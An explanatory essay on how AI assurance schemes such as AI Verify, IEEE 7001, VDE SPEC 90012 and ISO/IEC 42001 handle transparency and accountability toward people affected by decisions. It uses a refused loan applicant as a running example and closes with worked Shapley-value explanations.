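# Transparency and accountability as goals of AI assurance schemes

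## What is AI assurance, and what do transparency and accountability mean in it?

AI assurance means checking artificial intelligence systems, and the organisations that build and use them, so that other people can judge whether the systems deserve trust. The checks follow an assurance scheme, a set of rules that specifies what an assessor checks, against which criteria, and who receives the result. Most schemes name transparency and accountability among their goals. Roughly, transparency means that people should be able to find out what a system does and why, and accountability means that someone should have to answer for it when it does harm.

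Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan. The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. It scored her application with software from an outside company, the *developer*, and a clerk followed the score. She is the *affected person* because the decision is about her, though she neither chose nor bought the software. Several parties might want to investigate what happened, and they would need quite different information.

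| Who is looking | What they would need to see | What they would use it for |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | That software played a part, the main reasons for her refusal, the data about her that went into it, and where to object | Spotting an error and challenging the refusal |
| The bank | Evidence from the developer that the software works on customers like the bank's own and complies with the law | Deciding whether to buy it, keep it or restrict it |
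| The regulator | Documents on the design, data, test results and known limits, and records of how the bank supervises the software | Confirming compliance, or enforcing it |
| The auditor | The system itself or its inputs and outputs, plus agreed criteria to judge them by | Reaching a conclusion that others can rely on |
| The public | That the bank uses such software at all, and how refusals fall across different groups | Scrutiny, and pressure for better rules |

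The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body, drew up a similar list in *User needs for AI assurance* (2021), which says that affected people need to understand enough about the use of AI in decisions about them to exercise their rights. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly assigns system documentation to regulators and auditors, and the explanation of a single result to the affected person and whoever adjudicates the case. A long technical file might satisfy the regulator but be useless to the applicant, and the regulator would learn almost nothing about the bank's other customers from a letter explaining the applicant's result. For this reason, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) calls for separately designed explanations for developers, operators, supervisors, users and those affected.

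### Measuring, evaluating and communicating

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Measuring means gathering data, numerical or otherwise, on how a system works and what effects it might have. For the loan software, that could include how often people with good scores went on to default, and how refusal rates differ between groups. Evaluating means judging the system's risks and impacts, for instance against a benchmark from a technical standard or a regulator's guidance. Communicating means passing on the findings in an internal report, a dashboard, a public statement or eventually a certificate. The definition does not specify who should receive them.

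Assurance should produce well-founded trust. CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) distinguishes trust (someone relies on a system) from trustworthiness (the system deserves it), and describes two obstacles to matching them. The first is an information problem, because someone has to find out reliably whether the system deserves trust. The second is a communication problem, because people then need the evidence at a level of complexity they can handle. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Glossary of terms* similarly defines assurance by what it produces, "justified confidence" that a system works in its context in a trustworthy way and as claimed.

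CDEI also adopted the elements of an assurance engagement from accounting. An engagement has a subject matter, criteria to measure it by, sufficient evidence and a conclusion. It involves three parties: the one responsible for the subject matter, the practitioner who examines it, and the user who relies on the conclusion. When a bank buys scoring software, those parties would normally be the developer, the assessor and the bank. The applicant is a fourth party, and an engagement can have all the required elements without involving her.

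### Who does the checking, and by what means

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for checks against set requirements, sorts these checks by who carries them out. A first-party check is done by the provider, as when a developer tests its loan software before selling it. The check is still first-party if an outside consultant does it on the developer's behalf and under its control. A second-party check is done by someone with an interest in using the product, such as a bank that runs the software on its past loan applications before signing the contract. In a third-party check, the assessor must be independent of the product's provider and have no interest in using it.

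These labels matter because first- and second-party checkers have business interests in the outcome. CDEI warned that these interests would often make their assurance too weak a basis for trust, and that companies might commission checks selectively to improve their reputations. Internal checks can still have value, but their value for accountability depends on how much power and independence the internal unit has, according to *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026).

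*Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, research by Thinks Strategy and Insight for the UK government, notes that organisations use the same terms to mean different things, both within the UK and between countries. For example, NTIA refers to an audit by "a contracted second party", whereas ISO/IEC would class a consultant under the provider's control as first-party. Diakopoulos suggests calling a product team's examination of its own work an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise rather than an audit. The UK government uses "assurance" as an umbrella term that includes audits of every kind.

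An *impact assessment*, one of four assurance methods that come up often, is an attempt to anticipate a system's wider effects, usually before anyone uses it. The Canadian government requires its departments to complete one for automated decision systems, which CDEI described in 2021 as a questionnaire with 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation. Impact assessments depend heavily on judgement because the harms have not happened yet.

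An *audit* examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria, and much depends on who sets them. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) discusses a 2019 study of software that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The software used predicted future costs as a proxy for medical need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. An auditor who checked only how well the software predicted costs could have passed the system.

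ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines *certification* as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. *Accreditation* applies to the bodies that do the checking. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which is mainly a plan to improve and expand the market in assurance services, describes it as confirmation that an organisation can certify, test or inspect competently, impartially and consistently. The loan software might therefore carry a certificate from an accredited certifier, and the applicant could know this but still not know why the bank turned her down.

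### Three words that are easy to run together

*Transparency* means making information about a system and its use available to a particular audience. A bank that discloses its use of scoring software and publishes the software's error rates is transparent in one respect. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) ask companies that publish such material the right question: what information, for whom, and to inform which decisions? Error rates could help a journalist compare two banks, but they would hardly help a customer work out whether the bank had her income wrong.

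*Explainability* is the narrower property of being able to give understandable reasons for a system's outputs, either in general ("the score depends mostly on income and repayment history") or in one case ("the score fell because the file shows two missed payments last year"). Whether available methods can supply the second kind of reason is a hard technical question. If they can, the applicant can act on the reason, because she may know that the missed payments belong to somebody else.

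*Accountability* is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. This requires more than information, because the bank could publish everything and explain every refusal perfectly without having to answer to anyone.

The UK government's principles for AI put transparency and explainability together in one principle. A second, "accountability and governance", asks for effective oversight and clear lines of accountability across a system's life. A third, "contestability and redress", covers the ability to challenge a harmful outcome and have it put right. This division blurs the meaning of accountability a little, because a bank could do fairly well on the second principle by naming a responsible manager for each stage, while treating a customer's ability to challenge a decision as a separate matter. Accountability has to be owed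 to someone, so the useful test is to ask who that is.

### Accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, written in 2007 about the institutions of the European Union, the political scientist Mark Bovens complained that "accountability" had become a dustbin for good intentions, and tried to define it so that researchers could check for it in practice. A companion paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality for which we praise officials, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can hold them to account. Assurance schemes often invoke the virtue, but the people affected need a mechanism they can use.

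On the narrow definition, accountability is a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor must explain and defend its conduct to the forum, which can question it further and then reach a verdict. The verdict may have good or bad consequences for the actor. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. Bovens stated that transparency is not enough for accountability in this sense, because publishing information does not necessarily lead to scrutiny by a specific forum.

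In the case of the refused loan, the sequence starts with informing. The bank must be obliged to explain to a specific recipient how it reached the decision. A page about responsible AI on its website does not qualify, because the bank could write whatever it liked there and addressed it to no one in particular. The second step is questioning, so someone must be able to ask why a gap in employment counted against her, or whether the clerk was really free to depart from the score. The forum then judges whether the refusal was justified. Finally, there must be possible consequences, such as an order to reconsider, compensation or a fine.

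Bovens considered whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of sanctions. He decided that it should, because that possibility, even if nobody ever imposes a sanction, separates being held to account from merely providing information. He preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions", however, because ombudsmen in many countries have no formal power to punish but can be very effective at securing redress. Pressure can also be indirect, as when an audit office exposes mismanagement and parliament then presses the minister to act.

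The applicant could be the forum herself, but only in a weak sense. She can question the bank and form a view of its answers, but there is little she can do to it afterwards. She can't threaten to take her business elsewhere, as an ordinary customer could, because the bank has just declined it. In practice, she depends on a stronger body taking up the matter, such as an ombudsman, a regulator, a court, or at least an appeals desk with authority to overturn the score. Her position also depends on identifying the actor who must answer for the decision. CDEI observed that developers tend to say they only supply a tool and the buyer must use it properly, while the executives who buy it say the developer must make it work.

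Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same framework to AI, using loan decisions among the examples, and divides it into six states: a request for an explanation, a response, a debate, a judgement, a sanction and an update to the system. Kun is blunter than Bovens about sanctions ("If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability") and notes that work on AI tends to focus on the request and the response and neglect the debate. Kun adds the update, arguing that accountability exists to steer future behaviour and that rewards and punishments are only tools for doing so. Updating the system makes sense for the bank's customers as a group, but it doesn't help the woman with the refusal letter unless somebody also reopens her file. An assurance scheme can provide for correcting the system without providing for correcting individual decisions, or the reverse.

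### From information to consequence

Assurance schemes that promise accountability rely on someone producing information about the system, and on a forum receiving that information, understanding it, and using it to bring about a correction or a sanction. Any of these steps can fail. The bank may commission a thorough study of bias in its loan software and keep it confidential. It may send the study to a regulator who has no one able to understand it, or to a consumer group that understands it but has no power to make the bank act.

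An audit is an early step towards accountability. Diakopoulos argues that the information from an audit does not guarantee accountability, and that forums must work to understand, use and apply it. Even a flawless audit needs a forum with the competence and power to act on it. The quality of the audit still matters at that stage, because an organisation facing an awkward finding will look for weaknesses in the method, and the fewer it finds, the less room it has to dispute what follows.

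Sometimes an audit leads to redress for the people affected. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes an external audit of the algorithm that DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used for student grants. The auditors had access to the data and showed that the algorithm had a discriminatory impact. A compensation plan of 61 million euros followed, with refunds for more than 10,000 students. The same paper praises *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis systems on a diverse set of faces and exposed hidden bias. According to the paper, that audit led to fairer systems. This was a real improvement to the products, but the paper's account includes no refunds or reconsidered decisions for people whom the earlier versions had misjudged.

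A scheme can also work well for its buyers and regulators while the people affected by the AI system see nothing. In *Enabling trustworthy innovation by assuring AI systems* (2021), CDEI hoped assurance would let deployers inform affected people, such as a job applicant whose CV an AI tool had sifted. But in the roadmap CDEI published the same day, the information passes through several groups first. Developers communicate their system's trustworthiness to executives and users, executives pass on evidence of compliance to boards, users and regulators, and frontline staff communicate it to affected individuals. If any information reaches them, it is that the system complies, which doesn't explain why an applicant was refused. CDEI entered "N/A" in the column for affected individuals' own role in demonstrating trustworthiness.

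*Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, a white paper from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, accepts that justified trust must extend beyond those who buy and deploy AI to affected communities, and that this will require sharing information more widely. The UK government's introductory guidance recommends a simple, effective and clearly communicated appeals process. In its worked example of a bias audit, a company uses AI to sift job candidates, and a third-party auditor finds that the model is more likely to pass people who live in a certain area, which could be a proxy for ethnicity, age or disability. The auditor presents recommendations and helps the developers put mitigations in place, but the example includes no appeals process, and nobody contacts the candidates the model had already rejected.

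## How does a scheme turn these goals into things an assessor can check?

An assessor cannot directly observe whether a bank's loan software is transparent, so a scheme has to break that goal down into things a person can inspect, such as a letter, a log file or a test result. There are roughly five steps, though schemes name them differently. The *principle* is the goal, and the *criterion* states what would count as meeting it. An *indicator* is a sign of success that someone can look for. The *evidence* is the document or test result that shows the sign, and the *verdict* is the assessor's conclusion.

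For the woman whose bank refused her a loan, the requirement that affected people can obtain an explanation might break down like this:

| Step | In the case of the refused loan |
|---|---|
| Principle | Transparency |
| Criterion | People whom the bank refuses can obtain an explanation they understand |
| Indicator | The bank gives reasons with each refusal, in language an ordinary applicant can follow |
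| Evidence on paper | The bank's written policy, its letter template and copies of letters it has sent |
| Evidence from a test | Recent applicants read their letters, then state the main reason, point out any wrong data and say where to object |
| Verdict | Yes or no, a level, or a grade |

The documents show that the bank has a policy and sends letters, but only the test shows whether the letters are useful to the people who get them. The test also costs more, and someone has to decide how many readers must succeed before the bank passes.

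*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), a German specification for grading AI products, quotes the research group that devised its method as saying that there are "no deductive relationships" between the levels, so the people who write a scheme make value judgements at each one. For instance, they have to decide whether "explanation" means a list of factors or advice on what to change. The applicant usually has no part in that decision, and two schemes with the same principle can check quite different things.

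### AI Verify: a tick for each procedure

Singapore's AI Verify is a testing framework from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation. It covers 11 principles and breaks each into outcomes, processes and evidence. The company marks each process "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can add an explanation.

One check comes close to addressing the applicant's problem. When an AI system makes or materially influences a decision, the company should tell "those using or impacted by the system" which factors led to the decision and whether a machine made it wholly or in part. The evidence for this check is narrower, consisting of documents that show the company communicated the factors to *end users*, with the example "You are being shown this product because you bought this item."

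In online shopping, the end user is also the person affected, but in lending the end user may be a clerk rather than the applicant. The bank could then tick yes with some justification because the clerk's screen lists the main factors behind each score, even though the applicant is told nothing. The outcome this check belongs to also applies only "where possible", for instance where disclosure would not compromise intellectual property.

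All 13 transparency checks call for documentary evidence. One of them, on generative AI, covers whether people know that they are dealing with a machine and that its output may contain errors. Its suggested methods also include questionnaires and interviews with test subjects after they have tried the system. These give evidence of whether people understood that AI was present, but not of whether they understood the reasons for a decision.

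AI Verify also has technical tests. AI Verify Foundation's *Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in your organisation?* (2023) lists tests for fairness, explainability and robustness, which at that time covered models trained on labelled examples, as loan software usually is. The explainability test estimates how much each input, such as income or repayment history, contributes to the model's output. The bank can learn from it that repayment history dominates the score, but the result doesn't show an assessor whether the bank told anyone. AI Verify defines explainability in terms of the people who use a system to carry out a decision. It also notes that explaining a particular output may be impossible for some models, and recommends relying on other measures in that case, such as accountability and transparent communication.

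The framework defines accountability as "clear internal governance mechanisms for proper management oversight". The evidence for it includes a governance committee, training records, procedures for choosing suppliers and an incident plan. In Bovens's terms, the forum, meaning the body the company answers to, is mostly its own management. Another check calls for regular feedback from "AI actors", defined as those with an active role in the system's life cycle, which excludes a loan applicant.

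Some checks do concern people outside the company. One calls for a way for end users and other external parties to report harm, and another lists "mechanisms for recourse". The section on human oversight says that the company needs an escalation process for disputed decisions, and suggests a log of past disputes and their outcomes. Such a log could help an assessor judge whether the process works. If 4,000 people had disputed a refusal and none had succeeded, it would be hard to believe that it did. But the framework specifies internal documentation, such as a procedure manual, as evidence, and it sets no standard for how disputes should turn out.

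### IEEE 7001: levels for different audiences

Standard 7001 from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, instead sets a separate transparency scale for each of five audiences: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain the draft, which they helped write, in *IEEE P7001*. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the maximum achievable), and each level is a requirement that a system either meets or does not.

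For users of a robot, level 1 is a manual that describes how the robot behaves in different circumstances, and level 2 is an interactive simulation of the manual. Level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 answers "what would you do if…?" The draft leaves level 5 undefined. For accident investigators, the scale starts with a recording device, followed by standardised logs and then a record of the robot's reasons for its high-level decisions, with tools to visualise it. The working group deliberately set the upper levels beyond what most well-designed systems offered at the time.

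The standard covers software as well as robots, and Winfield and colleagues name loan recommendation systems as an example. But it is unclear whether a loan applicant would count as a user or as a member of the general public. If she is a user, she might eventually get an answer when she asks why the system scored her badly. If the clerk is the user, the applicant is part of the general public. For that group, level 1 requires the system to identify itself as a machine, and later levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. She could therefore learn that software had scored her and what data it recorded without learning the reason for her score.

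In a worked example, a fictional robot teddy bear earns levels 1 and 2 for users because it comes with a manual for parents and an interactive online guide. The assessment records what the manual covers, including the risk that a child comes to believe the toy cares for them. It does not test whether parents read the manual or understood the risk, because the assessor only has to determine whether a measure is "demonstrably present". The standard's definition of transparency is more demanding, since it requires information to be honest, relevant to the causes of the behaviour, and meaningful to the person who receives it.

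A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single audience. Loan software with a good manual for clerks could therefore comply while offering applicants nothing. Winfield and colleagues say that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading. They want the level for every audience reported, and expect an ethical risk assessment to guide which levels a system needs. That is sensible, but it leaves the choice of level to whoever specifies the system. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the standard is meant for designers and operators. The final version dates from 2021, and IEEE (2021) still lists it as active.

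### CertifAIEd: a case reviewed by a certifier

IEEE also runs a certification programme called CertifAIEd. A company collects evidence that its product meets each criterion, gets feedback from an assessor, and submits a document called a "Case for Ethics". IEEE says a separate authorised certifier then carries out an independent review, writes a detailed report, and grants the certificate and mark. This is closer to giving an account than a self-completed checklist is, because the company has to argue for its product and somebody else judges the argument. However, the account goes to a certifier. IEEE presents the certificate as a way to differentiate a product and give developers "peace of mind".

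IEEE (2022) published its transparency criteria with a warning that they are not an IEEE standard. The criteria include six "drivers", such as the organisation's governance, clear communication about what the system does, and whether users can understand the system well enough to decide about using it. They also include three "inhibitors", or reasons a company might disclose too little: deceptive design, fear of liability and protection of trade secrets. Listing inhibitors is a good idea that other schemes could copy, because a bank's lawyers, for example, may well prefer a vague refusal letter to a precise one that invites a claim. A companion document from IEEE (2022) applies the same method to accountability.

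The published transparency specification covers only the first of three levels of criteria, so it doesn't show outsiders all the criteria behind a certificate. Its list of stakeholders includes developers, regulators and end users, but has no separate category for people who are the subject of a decision.

### VDE SPEC 90012: a grade from A to G

Hauschke and Hildebrandt's German specification comes from VDE, an association for electrical engineering and information technology. VDE (2022) modelled it on the energy labels on household appliances, with grades from A to G for qualities such as transparency and fairness. The weakness of the comparison is that a refrigerator's electricity use can be measured, whereas transparency, as Winfield and colleagues point out, is not a single physical property.

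Among the published schemes compared here, though, this one deals most directly with explanations for affected people. An indicator under the heading "intelligibility" covers whether the developer designed the explanations to inform affected people adequately. For an A, the developer must have based them on feedback from affected people, and for a B, on feedback from specific groups of them. Explanations produced without their participation get a lower grade but still count as a partial success. The bottom grade, G, is for explanations not tailored to affected people at all. Even the requirement for an A is somewhat loose, because the examples of acceptable feedback include experience from tests of earlier products.

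A similar indicator for accountability gives the best grade only if there is a contact point with the information and power to give individual answers and to enforce a review of the system's characteristics. Another gives the best grade if anyone with a justified interest can use that channel, and a lower grade if only users can. The bank would therefore get the lower grade if the clerk could use the channel but the applicant could not. However, the review covers only the system, and the first indicator does not require the bank to reconsider her application.

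The grades are then averaged, which can hide much of this detail. Hauschke and Hildebrandt convert A to 0 points, B to 1 and so on down to G at 6. They average the points for a criterion's indicators and round the result to a whole number to get the criterion's grade, then average across the criteria to get the grade for the value.

Suppose nobody has designed the loan software's explanations for applicants, so it scores a G on that indicator. The other three indicators under intelligibility cover the choice of model, its explainability and the interface for users, and the software scores A, A and B on them. The average is (0 + 0 + 1 + 6) / 4 = 1.75, which rounds to 2, a C. Suppose also that the other three transparency criteria, on documentation and access, all score an A. The overall average is then 2 / 4 = 0.5, which the specification rounds up to 1, a B. A buyer who saw only the B for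 transparency on the label would not know that the explanations are inadequate for rejected applicants.

If the specification marks an indicator as a "negative anchor", a G on that indicator lowers the whole criterion to G, whatever the other scores. The indicator on explanations for affected people isn't marked this way, so a G on it need not lower the criterion to G. The specification also sets no minimum grade, though a government or a buyer could require one.

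The voluntary MISSION KI standard, a successor that draws on VDE SPEC 90012, does set minimum grades. It came out in November 2025 with funding from the German government. According to *MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, the assessor first decides how much protection each requirement needs in the particular use. A high need requires an A on a scale from A to D, and the product passes only if every criterion reaches its minimum, so a good score for documentation could no longer hide a bad one on another criterion. The result lapses if the system or its purpose changes significantly. But the standard is for systems below the high-risk threshold of the EU's AI Act, so the stricter rule applies to lower-risk systems. Companies can assess themselves, and outside validation is optional. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) promotes the result as proof of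 quality for investors, customers and regulators.

Work on German criteria continues. DIN's *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (2026), a specification from the national standards institute, appeared in August 2026.

### ISO/IEC 42001: a certificate for the organisation

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies to an organisation's management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles and routines it uses to govern its AI systems. A certificate is therefore evidence about the bank or the developer, and only indirectly about the loan software. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches the standard's controls to AI Verify's checks. The controls include an AI policy and its regular review, defined roles and responsibilities, a way to report concerns, documentation of data and other resources, and a process for assessing the impacts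 of AI systems and documenting the results.

The crosswalk pairs the controls on roles and on reporting concerns with AI Verify's accountability checks. The pairing makes sense because both treat accountability largely as a matter of internal organisation. Internal organisation matters because a regulator with a complaint will struggle to get an answer from a bank that has never decided who is responsible for its scoring software. But two banks could hold the same certificate even if one sends clear reasons for its decisions and the other sends a single sentence.

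### Who assesses, and how widely companies use the schemes

| Scheme | Who assesses | Result | Version | Evidence from affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify | The company or an external auditor | Yes, no or not applicable for each check, in a report the company can share | May 2025 | One fairness check lists feedback from people affected |
| IEEE 7001 | Designers and operators, among others | A level for each of five audiences | 2021 | None; the test is whether a measure is present |
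| CertifAIEd | An assessor, then a separate certifier | Report to the company, certificate and mark | Criteria of 2022 | None named in the published top-level criteria |
| VDE SPEC 90012 | The supplier or an outside tester | Grades from A to G | April 2022 | Needed for the top grades on explanations |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | Certificate for the management system | 2023 | None named in the control headings on policy, roles and impact assessment |

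The fairness check in the first row requires the company to get feedback from people the system affects and to offer redress "if feasible". It is the only requirement in the table that links evidence from affected people to a remedy, and the company judges what is feasible.

Figures on uptake are sparse, and they measure interest more than use. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* names a dozen organisations consulted, including Google, Microsoft and Singapore Airlines. AI Verify Foundation reports that a spring 2025 pilot, which paired companies using generative AI with specialist testing firms, drew participants from more than 30 organisations. IEEE runs a product registry for CertifAIEd, and VDE still presents version 1.0 of its specification to companies. The OECD catalogue listed no use cases for MISSION KI in January 2026, but the standard was then only two months old.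 For ISO/IEC 42001, the chair of the responsible committee refers to a "growing number of countries" without saying how many. None of this shows how many systems assessors have examined or how many improved as a result.

### A prototype for third-party assurance

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, January 2026), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes a scheme meant to fix several of these weaknesses. It sets five design requirements. An assurance process should examine both how people built a system and the resulting system. It should cover every stage from the first idea to monitoring, with everyone involved. It should also give assessors clear instructions, produce concrete recommendations, and rest on evidence that it is usable and effective. The last requirement matters because earlier research cited in the paper found that about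 two-thirds of tools for responsible AI had not even suggestive evidence of working in practice.

The prototype has four parts: a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage, an interview protocol with questions for each role, a second matrix describing four levels of maturity from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and a report template. The assessor identifies the people in each role, interviews them, collects data, code and documents, and grades the system against the maturity matrix.

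What sets the matrix apart is that it grades process and outcome separately. On whether a system suits the organisation, for example, the process row covers whether the team considered how staff do the task today. The outcome row covers whether the AI system is actually better than the existing arrangement. A team could do well on the first and badly on the second. The final verdict on the whole system is one of four:

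- The assessor had too little access to judge.
- The system falls short of baseline expectations.
- The system meets the baseline but lacks evidence of best practice.
- The system meets best practice.

A separate verdict of "too little access" is valuable because a company then can't pass by refusing to show its files.

The researchers tried the framework on two systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The firm had already abandoned the tool. The interviews suggested that this was because managers had wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, and nobody had adequately consulted the intended users. One designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The second was a system that a public agency was testing for allocating housing assistance. Seven people took part, including three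 who would use its output. One of these users wanted concrete information on the system's downstream effects, but said there was no way to get it.

Six practitioners in assurance, auditing or governance also gave their views after a ten-minute presentation. Most thought the framework was sound and easy to learn, though some worried that assessors would judge inconsistently. One could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to third-party assurance. Opinions formed after ten minutes are weak evidence that a method works, and Kim and colleagues call their results exploratory. A centre sponsored by the accountancy firm PwC provided part of the funding.

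The more serious gap is that the researchers interviewed nobody who needed housing in the pilots, although the framework lists "impacted communities" as one of six groups to interview. They also didn't collect the data, performance records or documentation needed to grade outcomes. So the pilots tested the half of the method that asks staff how they went about things, which existing schemes already handle fairly well, but not the half that might show whether a system serves the people it affects. Kim and colleagues acknowledge both limits and warn that organisations might use such a framework for performative compliance. They suggest studying whether publishing the reports regularly would help.

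### Is it enough to check that a procedure exists?

A company can pass most of the checks described here even if nobody outside it understands what it tells them. Its communication policy may produce unreadable letters, or its complaints channel may never change a decision. If transparency is meant to help the people affected, a scheme should check whether they can understand the letters and whether complaints can change decisions, not only whether the policy and the channel exist.

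It is reasonable for people who write standards to have assessors check whether a measure exists, because that question has a definite answer. Two assessors with the same file should reach the same verdict, and a company can know in advance what it has to do. Whether an explanation "works" is harder to assess because it depends on who reads it and what they wanted from it. Winfield and colleagues report that their working group sometimes struggled to foresee what an audience would use transparency for, and that without a purpose it was hard to say what to require or how to measure it.

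Checks on procedures are also good at finding missing procedures. If the bank keeps no record of the data behind a score, it can't explain a refusal six months later. A missing procedure is therefore strong evidence of failure, but schemes also tend to treat the presence of a procedure as evidence of success, which is a much weaker inference.

Repeatability doesn't make that inference valid, because a check can give the same wrong answer every time. A numerical metric, such as the one New York City prescribes for audits of hiring software, has the same limitation. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. The government also warns that certifying assurance processes while good practice is still emerging may imply a consensus that doesn't exist.

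A test with people can also be repeatable. A scheme could fix the number of recent applicants, the questions and the pass mark, so that a second assessor could run the same test the next year. The results would vary somewhat with the sample, as in any survey, and the scheme could allow for that. AI Verify already suggests interviews and questionnaires for one of its checks. The Australian Government's *Statement 27*, part of its rules for public agencies, requires explainability and transparency testing alongside tests of performance and human control. The method is available, but most schemes do not require assessors to use it with the people a decision affects.

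Such a test should give applicants a letter based on a file with a known error and count how many find the error. Asking them only whether they felt well informed would be a mistake. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model. Applicants also need to understand the questions. In the housing pilot, one staff member doubted that people in need of housing would understand the assessors' interview questions "at all". Assessors should ask applicants about the letter they received and what they did next, and ask developers about the stages of the AI life cycle.

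## Can an explanation show a person why a model decided against them?

Testing refusal letters on applicants only makes sense if the bank can work out why its software refused someone. There are four common ways to do this. The bank can use a model simple enough to read. It can calculate how much each input contributed to the result, which researchers call *feature attribution*. It can look for the smallest change to the application that would have altered the result, which is called a *counterfactual explanation*. And if a language model assessed the application, the bank can pass on the reasons the model wrote.

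Suppose the bank's software uses the following formula, and applicants need 50 points:

Score = 30 + income in thousands − 10 × missed payments + 2 × years at current address

The woman the bank refused has an income of 30 thousand, two missed payments on file and one year at her address. Her score is 30 + 30 − 20 + 2 = 42.

### A model simple enough to read

With the formula, she can check the sum herself. She can see that the bank used only three facts about her and that each missed payment took 10 points off her score. If both missed payments belong to somebody else, she can show that her score should have been 62. She is reading the model itself rather than a second calculation that explains it, so there is no risk that the explanation misdescribes the model. Amsterdam's city government also chose a readable model for its welfare-fraud software, though a more complicated one.

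Some lenders use neural networks or models that combine hundreds of decision trees, which nobody can read. Even a simple formula that uses three facts about an applicant doesn't quite tell her why she was refused. She wants to know which fact led to the refusal, and that depends on whom she compares herself with. Giving her the formula may not satisfy the law either, as the EU's Court of Justice made clear in a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet.

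### Dividing the blame among the inputs

Shapley values are now the de facto standard for feature attribution, according to Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing the result of a joint effort among the people who took part. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied the rule to machine-learning models in a method called SHAP.

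The method compares the applicant with a reference case, such as an average applicant with an income of 35 thousand, half a missed payment and four years at the same address, who would score 30 + 35 − 5 + 8 = 68. The woman scored 26 points less, and the method divides this difference among the three inputs by replacing the average applicant's values with hers one at a time. Her income lowers the score from 68 to 63, her missed payments lower it to 48, and her single year at the address lowers it to 42. The contributions are therefore −5, −15 and −6.

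The order of the inputs doesn't matter here because the formula just adds them up, but it does matter in most models. Suppose the software also took 6 points off anyone who earned under 32 thousand and had lived at their address for less than two years. Whichever of those two facts went in second would trigger the deduction and be assigned all 6 points. Shapley's solution averages the results over every possible order, so income and address would each be assigned 3 points.

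In general, the contribution φᵢ of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values from the comparison group, so the last bracket is the change in that average when i is added to S. The factor before the bracket is a weight equal to the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i, as *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) explains.

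An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when the applicant's own value for that input is added, taken over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. With three inputs, the change has a weight of 1/3 when the input is added first, 1/6 for each of the two ways it can be added second, and 1/3 when it is added last. Her missed payments change the score by −15 in every case, so their Shapley value is −15.

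Now compare her with a different average applicant, who earns more but has missed more payments:

| Average applicant | Their score | Income | Missed payments | Years at address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 thousand, 0.5 missed payments, 4 years | 68 | −5 | −15 | −6 | −26 |
| 45 thousand, 1.5 missed payments, 4 years | 68 | −15 | −5 | −6 | −26 |

The reason a model appears to have scored a loan applicant poorly can depend on whom the applicant is compared with. Missed payments might look decisive in a comparison with everyone the bank approved last year, and income in a comparison with the bank's customers in an expensive city. Both explanations are correct. The model, the applicant, the score and the size of the gap between the applicant's score and the group's are the same in each. Only the comparison group differs, and somebody at the bank or the software company chose it.

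That choice could matter a lot to her. If the letter gives only the main reason, then under the second comparison it would give her income. She would then have no particular reason to check the missed payments, which may not be hers.

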